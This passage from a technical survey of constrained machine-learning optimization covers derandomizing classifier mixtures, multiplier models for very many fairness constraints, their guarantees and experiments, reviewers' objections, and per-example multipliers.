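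| Business matching | 22.2% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 16.9% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 35.3% | 37.8% | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Splitting the data helped on three datasets but also raised the error on them, partly because the θ-player had only half as many examples. On Adult, it reduced the violation by 0.006 but raised the error by 1.3 points, which many users would not accept. On the business data, neither version satisfied the constraints even during training. Cotter and colleagues used oversized neural networks on Adult and COMPAS to produce overfitting, so the benefit of splitting may be smaller for a well-chosen model. They also tried ordinary Lagrange multipliers, which avoid the large matrix, and got similar results on every dataset except the business one. Ramirez and colleagues cite data splitting as one of the few methods aimed directly at the gap between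 training and deployment, which they still consider an open problem.

### From a mixture to a single model

Even a mixture of three models can be awkward to deploy. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter that blocks a message 99% of the time. If the filter picks a model at random for each message, a spammer who sends 200 copies has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Randomized models are also hard to debug, and they may give different answers to two identical loan applications.

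Many practitioners keep the last model from training, as Eban and colleagues did in 2017 with hinge constraints for both players. In the journal article, Cotter and colleagues also use the proxy-Lagrangian to produce single models, but without guarantees. They note that Agarwal and colleagues (2018) instead searched a grid of λ values for the best single classifier and found that it generally did as well on test data as the randomized one. A grid search becomes less practical as the number of constraints grows.

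Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta start from the finished mixture and try to preserve its overall rates without matching its behavior on each example. Let q(x) be the probability that the mixture labels x positive. The standard conversion labels x positive when q(x) exceeds 1/2, which can change the rates badly. If q(x) is 0.51 for everyone, the positive rate jumps from 51% to 100%. Hashing avoids this by computing a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from the features of x and labeling x positive when q(x) is at least that number. The same input always gets the same label, and over many different inputs the rates stay close to the mixture's. No deterministic method can keep them close when a single input is very common. If 20% of applicants have identical features and q is 1/2 for them, a deterministic method must give them all the same label, so some rate must change by at least 0.1.

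Hashing, however, can treat nearly identical people differently, and a spammer can defeat it by changing a few spaces. Grouping similar inputs before hashing helps, but fewer groups mean less accurate rates, and someone has to decide which inputs count as similar. On a law school dataset, thresholding changed the fairness measure by 0.11 on test data and hashing changed it by 0.03. On COMPAS, the changes were 0.00 for thresholding and 0.03 for hashing, so hashing is not always worth the added complexity. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) takes up a question they left open, whether a deterministic classifier can preserve both the overall rates and the similar treatment of similar people.

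The bound that Elenter and colleagues proved for rich model classes helps explain why keeping the last model often works. In their COMPAS experiment, they trained a small neural network whose predictions had to stay nearly the same when a person's recorded gender or race was changed. The last model and the randomized one had similar accuracy and constraint violations. A richer model class reduced the last model's largest violation by up to a factor of ten. But a rate is neither convex nor smooth in the model's outputs, so the bound does not justify keeping the last model in the problems that Cotter and colleagues designed the proxy-Lagrangian to solve.

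Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly aims to train a single model from the start. Ramirez and colleagues recommend ordinary Lagrangian updates as the default for large networks, with damping or the augmented Lagrangian if training oscillates. In two timing tests, the Lagrangian updates took about 5% and 2% longer than training with a fixed penalty. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that, with the augmented Lagrangian, the trained models approach an optimal feasible model as the multipliers approach their optimum, without averaging or randomization. The theorem assumes that each round finds the true minimum over θ, which SGD may not do. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that the augmented Lagrangian outperformed the ordinary one in fine-tuning language models with a constraint on each training example.

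*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* uses a simpler method for fair classifiers. It fixes λ at its average over training and minimizes once more, which may lose some accuracy or slightly violate the constraints. In the −θ² example, this method would return either 0 or 1, although the correct answer is 1/2.

Applying the augmented Lagrangian to a rate requires first replacing the rate with a function such as the hinge. The quadratic penalty then pushes the model to satisfy the hinge constraint instead of the rate constraint, which is what made the classifier on the Adult data too strict.

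## Multiplier models for very many constraints

LightTouch stores a probability for each of the m constraints, and the λ-player in the proxy-Lagrangian game stores a matrix with about m² entries. Neither approach works when the number of constraints is unlimited. A search engine that must treat two groups of documents fairly in the results for every query has one constraint per query, and users keep sending new queries. Limiting a classifier's error in every intersection of race, gender and age bracket requires a finite number of constraints, but each added attribute multiplies that number. Narasimhan and colleagues designed multiplier models for problems like these.

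Giving each query its own multiplier causes a problem beyond storage when the training data arrive as a stream in which each query appears once. The λ-player updates a query's multiplier only after the θ-player has used the old value, and training never uses the new one. If all the multipliers start at zero, the constraints have no effect on the model.

### A function in place of a list

A multiplier model is a function λ(u; xᵢ) that takes features xᵢ of constraint i and returns its multiplier. The parameters u are learned during training. For a search query, the features might be averages over the documents it retrieves. The Lagrangian becomes

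L(θ, u) = g₀(θ) + λ(u; x₁)g₁(θ) + … + λ(u; xₘ)gₘ(θ).

Each training step samples a constraint. The θ-player moves downhill on g₀(θ) + λ(u; xᵢ)gᵢ(θ), and the λ-player, which now controls u, sets

u ← u + η gᵢ(θ) ∇ᵤλ(u; xᵢ).

When the model violates constraint i, this update raises that constraint's multiplier and usually those of constraints with similar features. A new query therefore starts with a multiplier based on similar earlier queries.

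### Linear models enforce weighted combinations

Suppose each constraint has k nonnegative features, with k much smaller than m. Let M be the matrix with one row of features per constraint, and let the multipliers be Mu, with every uⱼ ≥ 0. Constraint i then has the multiplier Mᵢ₁u₁ + … + Mᵢₖuₖ. Collecting the terms that contain each uⱼ turns the constraint part of the Lagrangian into

u₁[M₁₁g₁(θ) + … + Mₘ₁gₘ(θ)] + … + uₖ[M₁ₖg₁(θ) + … + Mₘₖgₘ(θ)].

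This is the ordinary Lagrangian of a problem with only k constraints. Each of these constraints is a weighted combination of the original ones, with the values of one feature as the weights. A model that satisfies all the original constraints also satisfies the combinations, but a model can satisfy the combinations and still violate an original constraint, because slack in another can offset the violation.

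The simplest multiplier model shares one multiplier across all constraints, which enforces only their average. Suppose four constraint functions have the values +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. They average zero, so the shared multiplier stops changing even though two of the four constraints are violated. Adding a second multiplier doesn't help if the first two constraints share one and the last two share the other, because both averages are still zero. If the first and third share one instead, their average is +0.2 and their multiplier rises. The multiplier model's features therefore determine which violations training can correct. LightTouch's grouping avoids cancellation between constraints by using the largest violation in each group.

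Narasimhan and colleagues see an advantage in averaging constraints, because a multiplier model that is too simple to enforce every constraint still enforces some combination of them. They call this failing gracefully. For neural networks, this is an intuition without a proof.

Tightening the limit on the average may not reduce the worst violations, because the model can meet the tighter limit by improving further on examples that were already easy. *Every Sample Counts* tested this on a model that had to score relevant passages above irrelevant ones by a set margin. Stricter average limits left the largest violations about the same. The average violation over the worst 5% of test examples was 120 with one shared multiplier and 2.4 with a separate multiplier for each example.

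### What the guarantee measures

Because a simple multiplier model can miss violations, the guarantee has to depend on which multipliers it can produce. Narasimhan and colleagues measure total violation with a function Φ that must satisfy, for every randomized model,

Φ(E[g₁(θ)], …, E[gₘ(θ)]) ≤ max over u of λ(u; x₁)E[g₁(θ)] + … + λ(u; xₘ)E[gₘ(θ)].

The right-hand side is the most that the λ-player could gain from the constraints. A more flexible multiplier model can gain more, which allows a stricter Φ. For the four constraints above:

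| Multipliers the model can produce | Φ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One shared value between 0 and 1/4 | Average, if positive | 0 |
| 1 on every violated constraint, 0 on the rest | Sum of violations | 0.4 |
| The size of each violation, 0 on the rest | Sum of squared violations | 0.1 |
| 1 on any single constraint, 0 on the rest | Largest violation | 0.3 |

The largest constraint violation would be the most useful measure, but Narasimhan and colleagues think a practical multiplier model is unlikely to support it when there are extremely many constraints.

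The guarantee itself takes a few lines to derive. Multiply the constraint part of the Lagrangian by a fixed number R, and suppose the two players are close enough to a mixed equilibrium that they could gain at most Rε in total by changing their choices. Let θ′ be any feasible model. Its constraint terms are zero or negative, so its loss is at most g₀(θ′) whatever the multipliers are. It follows that, for every u,

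E[g₀(θ)] + R(λ(u; x₁)E[g₁(θ)] + … + λ(u; xₘ)E[gₘ(θ)]) ≤ g₀(θ′) + Rε.

First choose a u that makes every multiplier zero, which the theorem assumes is possible. This gives E[g₀(θ)] ≤ g₀(θ′) + Rε. Then choose the u that maximizes the sum in parentheses, which is at least Φ. Since E[g₀(θ)] can be at most B below g₀(θ′), where B is again the range of the objective, RΦ ≤ B + Rε. Setting R = 1/√ε gives

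E[g₀(θ)] ≤ g₀(θ′) + √ε and Φ ≤ B√ε + ε.

With B = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the objective is within 0.01 of the best feasible score and Φ is at most 0.0101. This bound also applies to each constraint's expected violation if Φ is the sum of violations, but a single constraint's violation can be far larger if Φ is the average.

The standard argument for reaching such an equilibrium assumes that the θ-player finds the exact minimum in every round and that λ is concave in u. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. Narasimhan and colleagues ran SGD for both players in their experiments. They also suggest that proxy constraints, which their theorem does not cover, could be added with some extra work.

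### Constraints on queries outside the training set

A ranking model also has to treat documents fairly for queries that were not in its training data. The usual proof bounds the gap between training and true values for each constraint separately and adds up the probabilities of failure. This is impossible with an unlimited number of constraints. Narasimhan and colleagues instead treat queries as random draws and define

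Φ(θ) = max over u of E[λ(u; x)g(θ; x)],

where x is a random query. They compare this with the same quantity averaged over n training queries. With high probability, the true value exceeds the training value by at most the sum of three terms: the complexity of the constraint functions, the complexity of the multiplier model, and a term proportional to 1/√n. The complexity here is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training queries.

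Each query contributes one term to an average, and more queries only make that average more accurate, so the number of constraints does not appear in the bound. The multiplier model's complexity does appear, because Φ takes a maximum over u and a flexible multiplier model can fit chance patterns in the training sample. With a separate multiplier for each query, the multipliers can match any pattern of signs, so the complexity term does not shrink as n grows. A more flexible multiplier model allows a stricter Φ but loosens the bound for new queries.

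### Three experiments

The first experiment used Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which communities had a crime rate above the 70th percentile. They defined overlapping groups by minimum shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, which left 535 groups after they dropped the smallest. The error in each group could be at most 0.01 above the overall error. The multiplier model took the three minimum shares as its input. The table gives averages over five runs, with violations at the 95th percentile across groups. The last row is an earlier method by Kearns and colleagues:

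| Multipliers | Training error | Training violation | Test error | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unconstrained) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| One shared value | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear model | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| One hidden layer | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Three hidden layers | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
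| FairFictitiousPlay | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Even the simplest multiplier models reduced violations on the training data, as expected from the idea of graceful failure, but only the two largest reduced them on the test data. The linear model's test violation of 0.14 was worse than with no constraints. The three-layer model lowered the test violation from 0.09 to 0.05 but raised the error from 0.15 to 0.21. That is a large increase, since a classifier that labels every community low-crime has an error of only 0.30.

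The lower violation also did not come with lower error in the groups with the highest error rates. Test error at the 95th percentile, calculated by adding the overall error and the 0.01 allowance to the violation, was 0.25 without constraints and 0.27 with the three-layer model. The constraint limits only the gap between a group's error and the overall error, and training narrowed that gap by raising error elsewhere.

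The second experiment imposed equal-opportunity constraints for three racial groups on the Adult data, with noisy group labels. Narasimhan and colleagues assumed they knew how often each noisy label corresponded to each true group. They required the constraints to hold for every assignment of true groups consistent with those frequencies. The number of assignments can grow exponentially with the number of people, so they sampled assignments and used a linear multiplier model. They compared this approach with two methods from Wang and colleagues, one that guards against the worst assignment and one that gives each person a probability of belonging to each group.

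At noise levels of 0.4 and 0.5, the multiplier model had test errors of 0.157 and 0.189, compared with 0.188 and 0.218 for the better of the two earlier methods, and it met the constraints on average. At 0.1, its error matched that of the probability method, but it violated the constraints by 0.015 on average, while the probability method met them with room to spare. At 0.2 and 0.3, its error was higher. The experiment is a weak test of constraint enforcement because even the unconstrained classifier violated the constraints by only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.05.

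The third experiment used MSLR-WEB10K, a Microsoft dataset for learning to rank search results. Narasimhan and colleagues divided documents into two groups by a quality score and considered pairs with one document from each group. The model makes an error on a pair when it scores the less relevant document higher. For each query, the error rate on pairs where the first group has the more relevant document could differ by at most 0.25 from the rate on pairs where the second group does. A small neural network set each query's multiplier from the average features of its documents. The comparison included a method from an earlier paper by Narasimhan, Cotter, Gupta and Wang, which enforces the same limit only on average across queries. Violations are at the 90th percentile of queries:

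| Training | Test error | Training violation | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.394 | 0.068 | 0.282 |
| Limit on the average | 0.400 | 0.060 | 0.246 |
| Multiplier model | 0.412 | 0.040 | 0.195 |

The trade-off was better here, with a test violation 0.087 lower than without constraints and an error 0.018 higher. Training took 6.8 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for the limit on the average. But with every method, violations were several times larger on test queries than on training queries, so the multiplier model solved only part of the generalization problem. The test set had 100 queries, so the 90th percentile depends on about ten of them.

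### The reviewers' objections

All three conference reviewers of Narasimhan and colleagues' paper supported publishing it, but they disputed what it established. The first wrote that the theorem "essentially bakes in its conclusion into its assumptions", because it requires a multiplier model rich enough to penalize violations. Narasimhan and colleagues replied that Φ plays no part in the algorithm and that every multiplier model has some compatible Φ. Both points are correct, so the theorem is not circular. But the form of Φ may be unknown for a neural network, in which case the theorem gives a user no limit on how much any particular constraint can be violated.

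The third reviewer objected that someone who writes down separate constraints needs each one to hold, whereas this method solves a problem with aggregated constraints. The reviewer's example was safety applications in which tens of thousands of constraints describe possible emergencies and a solution has to satisfy every one. Narasimhan and colleagues answered that a model may lack the capacity to satisfy so many constraints, and that it is unrealistic to expect an unlimited number of them all to hold. This answer is reasonable for fairness across search queries but not for the reviewer's safety example. In the published paper, they call the lack of a guarantee for every constraint the method's greatest weakness.

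The first reviewer also pointed out that Kearns and colleagues had already handled very many constraints in 2018. In each round, their method searches for the group whose constraint is most violated and penalizes that violation, so it needs no list of multipliers and works with the original constraints. Narasimhan and colleagues replied that such a search is impractical for ranking, because it would have to cover every query seen so far. They had also presented Kearns and colleagues' limit on the complexity of the groups as a major difference, but the reviewer corrected them, noting that the limit matters only for generalization. Kearns and colleagues' method does require a way to find violated constraints, while a multiplier model requires the right multipliers to follow a pattern it can learn.

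The last row of the Communities and Crime table compares FairFictitiousPlay directly with the three-layer multiplier model. Narasimhan and colleagues searched all the groups by brute force for this comparison, and the two methods' results differed by less than the standard errors. This experiment gives no reason to prefer a multiplier model on accuracy or fairness when such a search is computationally feasible.

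The second reviewer of Narasimhan and colleagues' paper suspected, correctly, that the basic idea had appeared in another field. *Model-Free Unsupervised Learning for Optimization Problems with Constraints* (2019) had already used a neural "multiplier network" to approximate multipliers that vary with the input. The meta-review recommended clear acceptance but asked for changes to parts of the framing that several reviewers had found misleading.

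### A separate multiplier for every example

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) returns to a separate multiplier for each training example. It minimizes an average loss while requiring g(θ; z) ≤ 0 with probability one over examples z. Suppose the class of models is not too complex and a model satisfies the constraint on all N training examples. Then, with high probability over the choice of those examples, the model's chance of violating the constraint on a new example has an upper bound that shrinks as N grows.

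This largely answers the aggregation objection, because slack on one example cannot offset a violation on another. The guarantee still allows a small share of violations and does not limit their size. If the share is 1%, all the violations could fall on one small group of users.

Coming close to the best objective value also requires the optimal multipliers to be bounded. Boero and colleagues give the example of minimizing (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0, but training on N samples gives the smallest sampled x. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/N if x is uniform, but only in proportion to 1/log N if values near zero are rare enough. The optimal multiplier is unbounded here because all its weight falls on the single point x = 0.

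Their remedy is to cap the multipliers. In a convex problem, capping them at c is equivalent to adding c times the average violation to the objective, so capping removes the requirement that every constraint hold. In their experiment, a network predicted whether a team of language-model agents would solve a coding task. Compared with ordinary training, capped training improved accuracy by 10.0% on the task source with fewer training examples and lowered it by 0.7% on the other.

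For neural networks, the guarantee is weaker when training uses multipliers. Boero and colleagues prove that at least one model that minimizes the final Lagrangian satisfies the constraints on nearly all new examples, but training may return a different one. Separate multipliers also bring back the original difficulty, because their number grows with the dataset, each needs repeated updates, and a new example has none.

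A multiplier model could remove that difficulty if the right multipliers are predictable. *Feasible Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that they are. It drops the average loss, requires only that every training example meet a loss limit, and finds that the multipliers correlate with how hard each example is to fit. *Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces the separate multipliers with a learned function of the example. It bounds the average of max(0, g(θ; z)), so slack on one example cannot offset a violation on another. The bound grows with the distance between the optimal multipliers and the closest function the multiplier model can represent. That distance is more informative than an unknown Φ, although nobody knows it in advance. The proof also requires losses that are convex in the model's outputs, which excludes rate constraints.

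The learned function worked about as well as separate multipliers in their test on making a language model forget selected training examples. It did worse on an electricity grid problem with hundreds of constraints per example, where its average violation was 2.70%, compared with 0.49% for separate multipliers. Its solutions cost 3.63% less than the reference optimum, probably because they violated the constraints more.
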